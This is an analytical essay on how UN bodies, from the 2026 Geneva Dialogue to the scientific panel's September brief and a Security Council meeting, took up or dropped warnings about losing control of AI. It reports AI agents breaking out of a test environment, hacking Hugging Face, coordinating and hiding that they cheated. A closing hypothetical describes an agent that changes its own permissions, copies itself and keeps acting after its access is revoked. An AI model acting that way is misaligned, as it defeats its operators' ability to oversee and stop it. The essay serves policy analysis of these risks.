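- Respondents chose themselves. A group with a policy team and a position to promote is much more likely to fill in a UN form than a small ministry, and one coalition's form may speak for a hundred organisations or for three.

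A tally like this could still help an organiser plan which rooms to book, and it could show that a subject had real support among those who cared enough to write. It wouldn't measure what the world's governments or campaigners think, and differences between groups would partly reflect who was in each group.

The written answers are more informative than the ticks. CFG, a European think tank, wrote that handing autonomy to AI "compounds", because people build their routines around what a system is allowed to do today and then find it hard to take the power back. It asked the Dialogue to commission a note on keeping such choices reversible for later generations. CFG was describing passive loss of control, which can happen without a machine rebelling. At least one contributor besides the panel had therefore raised the subject with the Dialogue's organisers.

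In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed, as one outcome, a framework for evaluating frontier AI, to be developed over the first two Dialogues. It also warned against "two days of scripted national statements".

### The warning on its way to Geneva

The warning had become more general before the delegates met. On its web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the UN wrote that the "central warning" was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This is a fair summary of the whole report, but it is so general that it applies equally to deepfakes, cyberattacks and agents that ignore instructions.

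Guterres picked out three lessons from the report, according to an ITU article republished by eTrade for all: the speed of AI development, the concentration of power, and the persuasiveness of AI-made falsehoods. He also said that AI was spreading faster than anyone could keep up with, "including the people building it". IT-Online also quoted him as saying the question is "whether we will govern it together – or let it govern us". Someone who had read the panel's entry on loss of control could recognize that risk in the remark, but other people would probably take it as a figure of speech.

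### The session on safety

The subject was most likely to come up on the second morning, in a session of nearly three hours on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The United Nations transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, shows that some of that time went to interoperability, which means making different countries' rules and tests work together. An official from the World Intellectual Property Organization opened by comparing AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but can be used with adapters.

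Both of the moderated panels that followed were about interoperability. The moderator asked Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a member of the scientific panel, where fragmented rules were causing trouble. She described the report's findings on late evidence, scattered governance instruments, the lack of independent testing and uncertain economic effects. In her closing minute she added developing countries, children, disinformation and mental health. She didn't mention loss of control, but she had been asked about something else and had little time, so the omission is weak evidence of her own views. It shows how the programme shaped which findings people heard, even from someone who helped write the report.

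Three speakers from the floor raised the danger directly.

The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, repeated the panel's finding that nothing guarantees that autonomous agents will follow instructions. Its speaker then applied the finding to the post, saying that when an automated system holds or clears a parcel, people should be able to trace and contest the decision, and a human should answer for it. In under three minutes, the speaker had turned the warning into a rule for customs checks. The agency was honestly working out what the warning meant for its own members.

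Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said that agents could cause severe harm before a human had time to intervene. It wanted stricter standards for more autonomous systems, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. Its speaker said that developers can already limit an agent to the minimum access it needs, but that how to govern many agents acting together is still a research question.

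The lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* was the most explicit, saying that keeping powerful agents under human control, so that "we can correct or stop them", was an urgent problem and that the risks of frontier AI could no longer be treated as speculation.

None of the three represented a government. Ten governments spoke in that session: Latvia, Brazil, France, South Africa, Japan, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Australia, Lithuania and Ethiopia. None of them described an AI system escaping human control. Brazil came closest, saying that humans must keep "final control" over decisions, and gave credit, jobs, health care and public services as examples. Bangladesh and Lithuania wanted a human in the loop for important decisions. France said companies were withdrawing models they considered too dangerous to release, and asked for independent evaluation before models are rolled out.

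Pakistan's delegate made the best case for connecting safety with development. He asked "by whom, and for whose interest" safety is defined. The ability to test AI is concentrated in the countries that build it, so everyone else has to accept assurances they can't check. He concluded that the capacity to evaluate AI should count as part of safety. His argument is stronger than the G77's usual appeal for skills and equipment because he explained what the capacity is for. It would apply to an agent that deceives its testers as much as to a biased model, although he didn't give that example.

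WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video and deepfakes, disagreed about what to prioritize. Its director said people think of catastrophe when they hear "safe", but the most widespread harm is that nobody can tell what is real. He asked the co-chairs to include this in their summary.

So there was some dispute about priorities, but nobody in the room argued that the panel was wrong about control.

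The session's two chairs then summed up. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, emphasized scientific evidence, a shared minimum baseline, independent testing, and disclosure and incident reporting by companies. Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora called for human oversight, shared incident reports and rules that adapt to "increasingly autonomous" AI. At the start of the session, she had also mentioned "effective revocation" for AI agents, meaning a way to withdraw their permission to act.

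At this stage, most mention of the danger had gone, but several remedies remained. Outside testing, incident reports and revocable permissions would all help against an agent that ignored its instructions. The format encouraged this emphasis on remedies, because a speaker who wanted to be useful would propose an action. According to the UN programme notes for another session, the discussions were meant to produce policy insights and "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs to consider.

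### What the co-chairs wrote

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors to the UN from El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the whole Dialogue. Closing the meeting, Tammsaar called the panel's message "sobering" and described it as capabilities advancing faster than "our ability to verify and govern them". He said the harms were already happening to real people, including children. He promised that the summary would reflect both convergence and the diversity of views, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

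The four areas of convergence in the Co-Chairs' Summary match the four sessions in Geneva almost one for one:

| Session | Area of convergence | Left out of that area |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | AI's promise for sustainable development, if its opportunities are "weighed against its risks" | Any particular risk |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and investment to close them | The power of the companies that own the technology |
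| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; interoperability | Cooperation on "inclusive and interoperable approaches" | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights, and "in particular protecting children" | Transparency, accountability and human oversight |

The session on safety and interoperability became an area on cooperation and interoperability. The words "safe", "control" and "oversight" don't appear in any of the four areas.

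The list of these areas is only part of the summary and records where the co-chairs thought opinion was coming together. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes the summary as also covering the main discussions, so the list does not show that the co-chairs ignored what the postal agency or the scientists had told them. However, a ministry preparing for the next Dialogue is most likely to reuse the list.

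The four areas don't name several of the panel's other concerns either, so loss of control wasn't singled out. The panel had warned that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture", and it had written at length about disinformation and AI's use of energy and water. Someone trying to keep superintelligence off the agenda would have had no reason to drop energy and water use as well.

Of the four outcomes described at the start, the convergence list comes closest to "never taken up", in the version where the authors had seen the concern and left it out. The word "risks" includes every risk, which is an argument for absorption, but it is too broad to give a government anything to act on. Replacement is harder to defend because the panel's report was not a draft of the summary, so there was no sentence about control to replace.

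### Explanations from the programme and the mandate

The co-chairs settled the meeting's outline before the panel published anything. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes their draft note on the themes, which governments received well, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing Transregional Partnerships in Challenging Times*. According to the United Nations, the sessions combined themes from resolution 79/325, pairing safety with interoperability, for instance, and human rights with transparency and oversight. When the panel issued its warning, the meeting already had four thematic sessions, and none was named for the risk in the warning.

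The summary also reuses a good deal of agreed language. It copies the theme "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" word for word from the resolution. The phrase "inclusive and interoperable approaches" was in the title of the governments' plenary session.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because "safe, secure and trustworthy" is agreed language too. It is the first theme in the resolution, and the General Assembly put it in the title of its first resolution on AI. The co-chairs could have copied it without offending anyone. The Dialogue's development purpose, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, explains why development comes first, but not why the co-chairs left out a theme that the mandate listed by name.

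The co-chairs included children in an area of convergence, even though no session had children in its title. They were evidently able to add topics raised in the panel's report or by participants. The panel's report contained both warnings, but the co-chairs included only the one about children.

### Why children and not control?

Many people in Geneva talked about children. France, Bangladesh, a Mexican academic, Demirköz and Finlay all mentioned them in the safety session alone, and Romania called their protection one of the most important issues in the closing plenary. Only three speakers in the safety session had warned directly about controlling AI agents, so an accurate list of the participants' shared concerns would include children but not the control of agents.

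This is a version of the consensus explanation. Convergence requires a fair number of people to say similar things, and most governments said nothing about control. In the usual version, diplomats drop a sentence because somebody objects to it, but there is no sign of an objection here.

The same pattern appeared outside the UN and among rich countries. At the G7 summit in France that summer, leaders made commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated child abuse material. Their other AI discussions covered supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments already have laws and ministries for children, and voters who worry about them, but very few have anyone whose job is to stop a runaway AI agent.

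Civil society groups that attended the meeting published a joint account of it and asked for its points to have "recognition in the Co-chairs' summary", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. The red lines they asked for, as CADE reported them, also didn't include AI that escapes control. In its own account of the Dialogue, the ITU grouped red lines under human rights.

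Who attended matters here, but the totals don't help much. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, while CADE gives 163 countries and just over 3,000 people. Tammsaar's similar figure of 4,200 was for registrations, which may explain the gap. By either count the meeting was large, and each speaker had little time. In the safety session, the chairs called on several delegations that were not in the room, including Iran, Botswana and Togo. An Indian researcher couldn't get a visa in time, so a colleague read her statement.

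No American or Chinese government delegate spoke in that session, and neither did any company that trains frontier models, although these governments and companies would have to keep such systems under control. Their absence made the discussion thinner, but it is weak evidence that great powers shaped the summary. A chairs' summary needs nobody's approval, so the United States and China had no veto over it, and both co-chairs came from small states. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of co-chairs as an effort to move attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings. The co-chairs may have avoided subjects that would annoy a large country, but that would be an odd reason to avoid the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", since the United States had drafted the resolution that made it famous and China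 had supported it.

### Did the agencies steer the summary towards their own work?

According to the United Nations (2026), ITU, UNESCO, the Secretary-General's office and the UN's digital office coordinated the Dialogue's secretariat. All four have capacity-building programmes. On the second afternoon, ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme presented a new version of their AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue of the UN's work on AI. UNESCO's representative counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. These organisations have good reason to welcome a summary that calls for more of the work they already do.

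This explanation fits the prominence of capacity-building, but it fits less well with the omission of loss of control. Five of the nine rapporteurs who supported the scientific panel came from UNESCO and ITU, so the same two agencies helped produce a report that names loss of control and a meeting whose list of convergences doesn't. The difference lay in who was responsible for the wording. Forty experts decided what went into the report, while two ambassadors had to describe what the governments at the meeting seemed to agree on.

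The best-supported account is that an outline fixed in advance gave safety half a session, few people used that time to talk about control, and the co-chairs reported what they had heard most. This does not explain why they left out even the familiar phrase about safe AI. Their drafts or notes from the secretariat might show why.

The next Dialogue will test part of this explanation. According to the United Nations, it will be held in New York in May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on technology for the Sustainable Development Goals. If the organisers give control its own session, governments come prepared to discuss it, and it still doesn't reach the list, then the outline wasn't what kept it off.

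### Three theories about ideas that change as they travel

Social scientists have studied similar changes for decades, and three of their theories make different predictions about Geneva.

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, argued in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that regions rarely accept or reject a foreign norm whole. Local leaders rework it to fit what they already believe, and prefer norms that strengthen their own standing. In Southeast Asia, his main case, governments took the European Cold War idea that rivals should seek security together and turned it into informal regional talks that suited their habits. They were much less receptive to ideas that would have let neighbours interfere in one another's affairs.

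Acharya's theory predicts that diplomats at the UN would keep the warning about control but restate it in terms of equality and sovereignty. Pakistan did almost exactly that when it said that countries need the capacity to check AI for themselves. The co-chairs' convergence list fits the theory less well. It would fit perfectly if it said that every country should be able to test AI agents and have them stopped, but the co-chairs wrote about capacity to "develop, govern and benefit from AI", a phrase that doesn't mention the danger.

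In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied how people cooperate without agreeing, using the case of a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its scientists wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid, but they could all work with the same specimens, maps and forms. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, meaning that each group can use them in its own way while all the groups still recognize them.

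"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" looks like a boundary object. In one morning it covered parcels, deepfakes, minority languages, Japan's growth strategy and agents that might not stop when told. But the theory predicts that a term so useful to everyone will last, and this one disappeared from the list. The museum also required collectors to record where and when they caught each animal, so the scientists got the details they needed even from people who didn't share their interests. Geneva had no similar requirement. A common form for reporting AI incidents could provide one, which a slogan can't, if people had to state on it whether an agent had acted outside its instructions.

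James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) is the most critical of the three. Ferguson, an anthropologist, followed a rural development project in Lesotho in the 1970s and 1980s. Many families there lived on wages that men earned in South African mines, under apartheid. Aid agencies could do nothing about apartheid but could supply roads and training, so they described the country as a land of isolated farmers who were poor because they lacked roads, markets and training. The project largely failed to change farming, but it extended the government's reach into the mountains.

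His theory predicts that a development organisation will treat questions of power as shortages of skill and equipment, and end up with more work. The second area of convergence fits this prediction well. The panel had written that a handful of firms decide on safeguards and on who gets access to their models. The co-chairs' list instead describes "persistent divides" to be closed with investment, partnerships and knowledge-sharing, and calls the UN a "distinctive convening platform" for the work.

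Ferguson's account fits the treatment of control less well. The agencies he described turned a political problem into a technical one, but the panel had already presented loss of control largely as a technical problem, in which tests are unreliable and the necessary methods don't exist yet. The co-chairs could therefore have included it even if they had wanted only technical problems on their list.

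## What happens when superintelligence is put to the UN in its own words?

In Geneva the organisers had set the agenda before the scientists reported, so loss of control had to fit into a session on another topic. Experts have also approached the UN more directly. In May 2025 a panel working for former presidents of the General Assembly asked for a special session on artificial general intelligence. That September, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on red lines for AI. A year later the UN's own scientific panel published a brief with "the Risk of Losing Human Control" in its title.

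### The former presidents' report

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. It falls short of superintelligence, but many who worry about AGI expect it to lead to superintelligence.

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly is a group of former holders of the Assembly's one-year presidency. It dates from 1992 and has no authority over member states. David Wood, in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), compares it to Britain's House of Lords, but this overstates the Council's power, since the Lords can delay a bill.

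At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the Council called for a panel of AGI experts. Jerome Glenn, who runs a network of futures researchers called the Millennium Project, chaired the panel. The other eight members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and the Chinese scholar Lan Xue. Russell had just co-chaired the OECD's group on AI futures, and Tallinn had sat on the UN's AI Advisory Body. Neither group had made superintelligence a main subject, so the change had more to do with the panel's assignment than with its membership.

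The Council asked for a report on a kind of AI that does not exist yet, on the grounds that UNESCO, the OECD and others had covered narrower systems. It also told the panel to "stress the urgency" of the issue before the panel had made any findings, so a sceptical government could fairly discount the report's claims of urgency a little.

The panel argued that the dangers of today's AI come mostly from people who misuse it, whereas AGI could make and carry out harmful plans of its own. All the members thought AGI could arrive within the decade. They warned that the race among companies and countries to build it pushes safety aside and could produce a system that nobody can bring back under human oversight. They listed this loss of control first among six dangers. The others were weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, concentrated power and inequality, existential risk, and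 the loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI would bring. The panel added that AI developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing these outcomes with high confidence.

It asked the General Assembly to hold a session devoted to AGI and to consider four measures there:

- **An observatory** to follow AGI research and warn governments early.
- **A certification system** for secure and trustworthy AGI.
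- **A framework convention** with tiers of risk, licensing for the higher tiers, and red lines or tripwires on development.
- **A feasibility study** for a UN agency, perhaps modelled on the IAEA.

Where the published text should explain the second item, certification, it repeats a sentence from an earlier section about AGI arriving within the decade. Glenn (2026) supplied the explanation a year later in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council. Certifiers would verify that a system is aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive. This is a reasonable goal, but it requires tests that a deceptive system can't fool, and the UN's scientific panel has since found that leading systems are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them.

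The report also contains more development language than its reputation suggests. The summary in the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), mentions the Sustainable Development Goals in its first paragraph and the fair sharing of benefits in its third. Some of the UN vocabulary was added late. When Glenn presented the report in Bratislava in April 2025, a former Assembly president asked for a paragraph on how it related to other UN initiatives, according to Glenn's *Mini Trip report* (2025). The published version has a whole section on how its proposals serve the Pact for the Future, the Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's Recommendation. The former president evidently thought that a warning about AGI would be better received with such references. Nothing in the published report suggests that the warning was weakened to make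 room for them.

### What governments did with it

The Council welcomed an interim version of the panel's report, and the panel formally submitted its report to the Assembly's president. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) promised official briefings in the following months. In September 2025, Glenn joined the Council for dinner with the new Assembly president, Annalena Baerbock. Glenn's *Mini Trip Report* (2025) listed AGI governance among the priorities discussed there, along with the idea of a working group on it within the UN's new scientific panel. The Millennium Project (2025) hoped the week's meetings would lead to an informal group of countries.

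By May 2026 the scientific panel had no AGI working group, and Glenn's slides still listed the special session "for discussion," next to "More Club of Rome letters?" These accounts come from the people promoting the session, who named no government that backed it, though they would have had good reason to.

News outlets made the report sound more official than it was. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* presented it as a warning from the United Nations. A diplomat would have known that it was not binding and that no member state had asked for it.

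The campaign also addressed its letters to people who cannot call a special session of the Assembly on their own authority. Under the UN Charter, a special session needs a request from the Security Council or from a majority of members, which today means 97 governments. Glenn's organisation, the Millennium Project, had been asking for the session since before the panel wrote anything, and its *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024) had 230 signatories. Another letter followed in March 2026. It was addressed to the Assembly's president, the Secretary-General and the co-chairs of the scientific panel, according to The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026).

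Alarming vocabulary was probably not what put governments off, since the United Nations scheduled a high-level meeting on the "existential threats posed by sea level rise" for September 2026. Low-lying island states had spent years gathering support for that subject, while AGI had the backing of distinguished experts but no group of states.

### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the General Assembly. Three non-profits organised the call: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California. The first signatories included ten Nobel laureates, a former president of Colombia, Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Fry and staff of the leading AI companies.

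The letter warned that AI's "current trajectory presents unprecedented dangers", as quoted in The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). It listed engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and loss of control among the risks. The signatories wanted an international agreement on clear and verifiable prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to SpaceDaily's article of the same title (2025), they wrote, "Governments must act decisively before the window for meaningful intervention closes."

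The organisers left governments to choose the prohibitions, but offered examples such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. They probably avoided a definite list to keep support broad. A novelist, a former head of state and an OpenAI engineer can all agree that some prohibitions are needed, but each specific one would have lost a few signatures.

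An attempt to write the list supports that guess. In December 2025, The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes, UNESCO and the OECD. They identified seven areas for red lines, from the manipulation of children to loss of control, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* cautions that not everyone agreed with the specific proposals.

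The discussion of loss of control was unusually concrete. Some participants wanted to ban systems that update themselves continuously while in use, because their abilities could grow faster than anyone can monitor. Others wanted to deny advanced models access to money and to the hardware they run on, or to ban hidden channels through which AI systems could coordinate. Superintelligence came up by name, as the possible result of AI that improves AI.

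Limits on AI would be difficult to set and enforce. AI already helps to train and improve other AI, so any limit on self-improvement would fall at a more or less arbitrary point in a continuous process. A capable model denied access to money might persuade a person to obtain it. A system might behave well under test and pursue something else afterwards. Governments would probably claim exemptions for national security, and a universal rule on self-improvement would need the United States and China to coordinate.

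Red lines that prohibit a behaviour of an AI system, such as copying itself to another computer, are harder to obey than those that prohibit a use of AI, such as social scoring. People can comply with a ban on a use by not doing it, but a developer can comply with a ban on a behaviour only if it can guarantee what its system will do. The scientific panel found in July 2026 that no such guarantee exists for AI agents. Taken literally, a red line on behaviour might therefore prohibit much of frontier AI, which some signatories would welcome and others surely would not.

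States have done little in response to the call. Days after its release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense asked the AI company Anthropic to drop two red lines from its contract, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both resemble examples the organisers had suggested. Some partial prohibitions exist, including the banned practices in the European Union's AI Act and an understanding between Washington and Beijing that AI will not decide on a nuclear launch, but they predate the call. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had no global agreement.

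### The brief of September 2026

The UN's scientific panel had not named loss of control among the likely subjects for its short briefs. Events chose the subject.

The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems between May and July 2026 had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems. They worked together, and some tried to hide that they were cheating on the test. People then stopped them.

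The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated two weeks after the Geneva meeting, classifies the event as an incident because a malfunctioning AI system led directly to a cyberattack. That is blunter than anything in the OECD's submission to the Dialogue a month earlier. But an AI system wrote the summary from news coverage, and the OECD warns that the summary does not represent official views.

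The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York. The July report had given loss of control three sentences and no reference. This time the panel had disclosures from both companies, a case from outside a laboratory, and an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. This covers systems that are neither hostile nor especially clever, but it leaves out cases where people slowly hand over their decisions to machines they could still switch off.

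Bengio explained the rest of the argument in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief. Researchers had long warned of three conditions:

- **A misaligned goal.** The agents pursued a good result on the test by means their developers had not intended.
- **The capability to pursue it.** They were skilled enough to find ways past the restrictions.
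- **An environment that allows it.** The barriers around the test were too weak.

He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The list closely resembles the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also led. So safety research reached a UN document almost unchanged, without being recast as a question of skills or digital divides.

A careful delegate might notice a gap in the argument. If all three conditions were present and people still stopped the agents, the conditions alone don't produce a lasting loss of control. One answer is that OpenAI did lose control for a while, since it failed to constrain its agents reliably. The panel more cautiously treated the incident as an unusually clear warning about one way people could lose control. It then argued that stopping these agents doesn't prove people will be able to stop more capable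 ones, which is hard to dispute.

The panel also acknowledged that the companies may simply have overlooked basic cybersecurity, described in the press release as the "default interpretation". The more serious concern is that today's training may give agents their own goals, which they then pursue by deliberately breaking safety rules and hiding it. Better barriers would address the cybersecurity problem, but they might not stop a system that understands them and plans around them.

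### No probability and no recommendations

The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also declined to treat that uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable".

This was a defensible choice, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and expert opinion ranges from extinction being plausible to there being no danger at all. Forty people who need broad agreement would have produced either a range too wide to use or a number that half of them rejected. But the choice doesn't help a finance minister who has to compare the value of a safety institute with that of a vaccination programme, and it lets anyone inclined to do nothing point out that the scientists wouldn't commit themselves.

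The brief makes no recommendations because the panel's mandate rules out prescribing policy. Instead, it describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, and offers these practices as options. Panel member Qinghua Lu added that these practices may not be enough as agents become more autonomous.

Bengio was under no such restriction when he spoke for himself two days later, and he asked the Security Council for a licensing system for frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Comparing his statement with the brief gives some idea of what the mandate kept out. The mandate may also have helped the brief, because governments have little to vote against in a document that contains no proposals.

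### How the UN system passed it on

After Geneva, the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), whose purpose is economic development, reprinted the panel's press release as *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026), keeping "loss of control" in the headline. The commission did not recast the warning as one about capacity-building, though reprinting a press release takes little effort and so is not evidence of its priorities.

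The UN's news service did edit the brief. Its story, published by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), kept the fear that people might one day be unable to "steer, constrain or stop AI". But it reported that the panel "calls for" safeguards, when the panel had avoided recommendations, and it described agentic misalignment as agents acting "in a similar way to a threat", which doesn't explain the term. The distortion here came from haste and made the brief sound more demanding than it was.

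António Guterres had already gone further. Days before the session, he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In 2023, he had attributed talk of existential risk to the people who built AI rather than making the claim himself.

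### What governments said

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Much of the interest was in access to the technology or in autonomous weapons, rather than in superintelligence. President Zelenskyy of Ukraine, for example, was talking about drones when he warned that machines might soon decide what happens on the battlefield.

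US President Donald Trump was one of the few leaders to use the term "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly, but he did so while opposing international control of AI. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added.

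Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. President Macron of France combined the language of risk and development more neatly than most UN documents have. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the models it uses. He gave the same reason for both, which was dependence on a handful of companies.

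On 23 September, while the Assembly marked the fortieth anniversary of the Declaration on the Right to Development, the Security Council met on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, had to explain why this was the Council's business, and argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain. That argument is about people misusing AI, so the Council took up loss of control partly because of a different danger, much as UNESCO could discuss AI only through education and culture. The panel had offered a more direct justification when it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the principle that a threat to one state concerns all of them.

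The speakers described the risks explicitly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments for common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control, and for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, which would amount to a first red line. Bengio told the members that the dangers were "real and imminent" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

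Several governments agreed with them. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right to admit that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". Britain's 2023 statement to the same Council had dealt with weapons and disinformation. France's foreign minister compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Liberia's ambassador warned against letting today's hesitation "become tomorrow's catastrophe".

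Kratsios answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked technological cliques and "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models. Both men talked about who would hold power over AI. Neither is on record disputing the panel's account of what the agents had done.

### Experts, ministers and negotiators

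The UN is able to speak of loss of control. In one week of September 2026, its scientists, its Secretary-General and members of the Security Council all did so.

The narrower claim that experts can raise the subject but negotiators leave it out is harder to dismiss. It fits the four texts agreed by August 2025, but those texts came before the brief, so they can't show how negotiators would respond to it. The former presidents' report is a somewhat better test, because the Assembly's president had it for about three months before governments adopted resolution 79/325, which doesn't mention AGI. But governments had been negotiating since January about how to set up a panel, and they never aimed to list dangers.

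Experts also disagree. Glenn's slides of May 2026 include a message attributed to Bengio, which says that most members of the scientific panel worried far more about current harms, inequality and human rights. It describes "pushback against what is more hypothetical" from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, and says the panel would mention deception by AI but not loss of control as its consequence. This account is second-hand, from someone who wanted the panel to do more on AGI. It was also too pessimistic, since the July report did include an entry on loss of control. But if the account is roughly right, scientists were the first to resist the warning inside the UN, and an incident changed the panel's output more than any choice of words did.

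Miliband and his French colleague spoke as plainly as the scientists, even though they are ministers representing governments. That is hard for the theory to explain, but they were speaking at a Security Council briefing, where a speech needs only one government's approval. Turning those speeches into a Security Council resolution would require the United States not to use its veto.

No country has a veto in the Assembly, which appointed the scientific panel over American opposition and could in principle adopt the panel's definition the same way. But most frontier companies are American, and a text their government had voted against would have little influence on them. European governments may also be reluctant. Three weeks before the Council met, the UN analyst Richard Gowan said of the United States and the EU's members that "they don't want UN regulation of AI", as quoted in The National's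 *UNGA 2026* (2026). France's speech suggests that this was too sweeping, but the governments most worried about control are also looking outside the UN. Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20, which it leads in 2027, and the United States and China have made a narrow deal of their own on AI incidents. If negotiators do soon write about losing control of AI, they may do so in forums where most of the G77 has no seat.

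## What is lost when loss of control is written as bias, jobs or a digital divide?

Suppose a company rents out an AI agent that orders medicines for hospitals in several countries. Its operators tell it never to change its own permissions, but it does so anyway, copies itself to servers the company doesn't run, and keeps placing orders after the operators revoke its access. This hypothetical case goes further than the OpenAI incident of 2026, in which people stopped the agents.

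An official could reasonably describe the same agent in four other ways. It may order too little for clinics with patchy records, which is a bias problem. It does work that purchasing clerks used to do, which is a jobs problem. Hospitals in poorer countries depend on it and couldn't build their own, which is a digital divide. Nobody was supervising it properly, which is a failure of human oversight.

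| Problem as written | Who causes the harm | Who must act | By when | Can it be undone? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The agent, because of how its developer trained and released it | The developer, and governments able to regulate it | Before the agent is capable enough to escape | Perhaps not | Operators can stop the agent even if it works against them |
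| Bias | Developers and hospitals that rely on skewed data | Developers, hospitals and auditors | Before use, and whenever an audit finds a gap | The model, usually; the harm to patients, not always | The agent serves all groups of patients equally well |
| Jobs | Employers that replace staff or make their jobs worse | Employers and labour ministries | As the work changes | Partly, through retraining and income support | The clerks find decent work |
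| Digital divide | Firms and countries that hold most of the computing power and skills | Richer governments, development banks and suppliers | Over years; the Sustainable Development Goals run to 2030 | Mostly, though early leads can last | Every country can use, build and test such agents |
| Human oversight | Supervisors who don't intervene, or designers who gave them no means to | Developers and hospitals | Before use and throughout it | Yes, if someone steps in early enough | A competent person can override the agent |

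A government could achieve everything in the last column for bias, jobs and the digital divide while the agent kept running on its borrowed servers. Only the human oversight version has a chance of stopping the agent.

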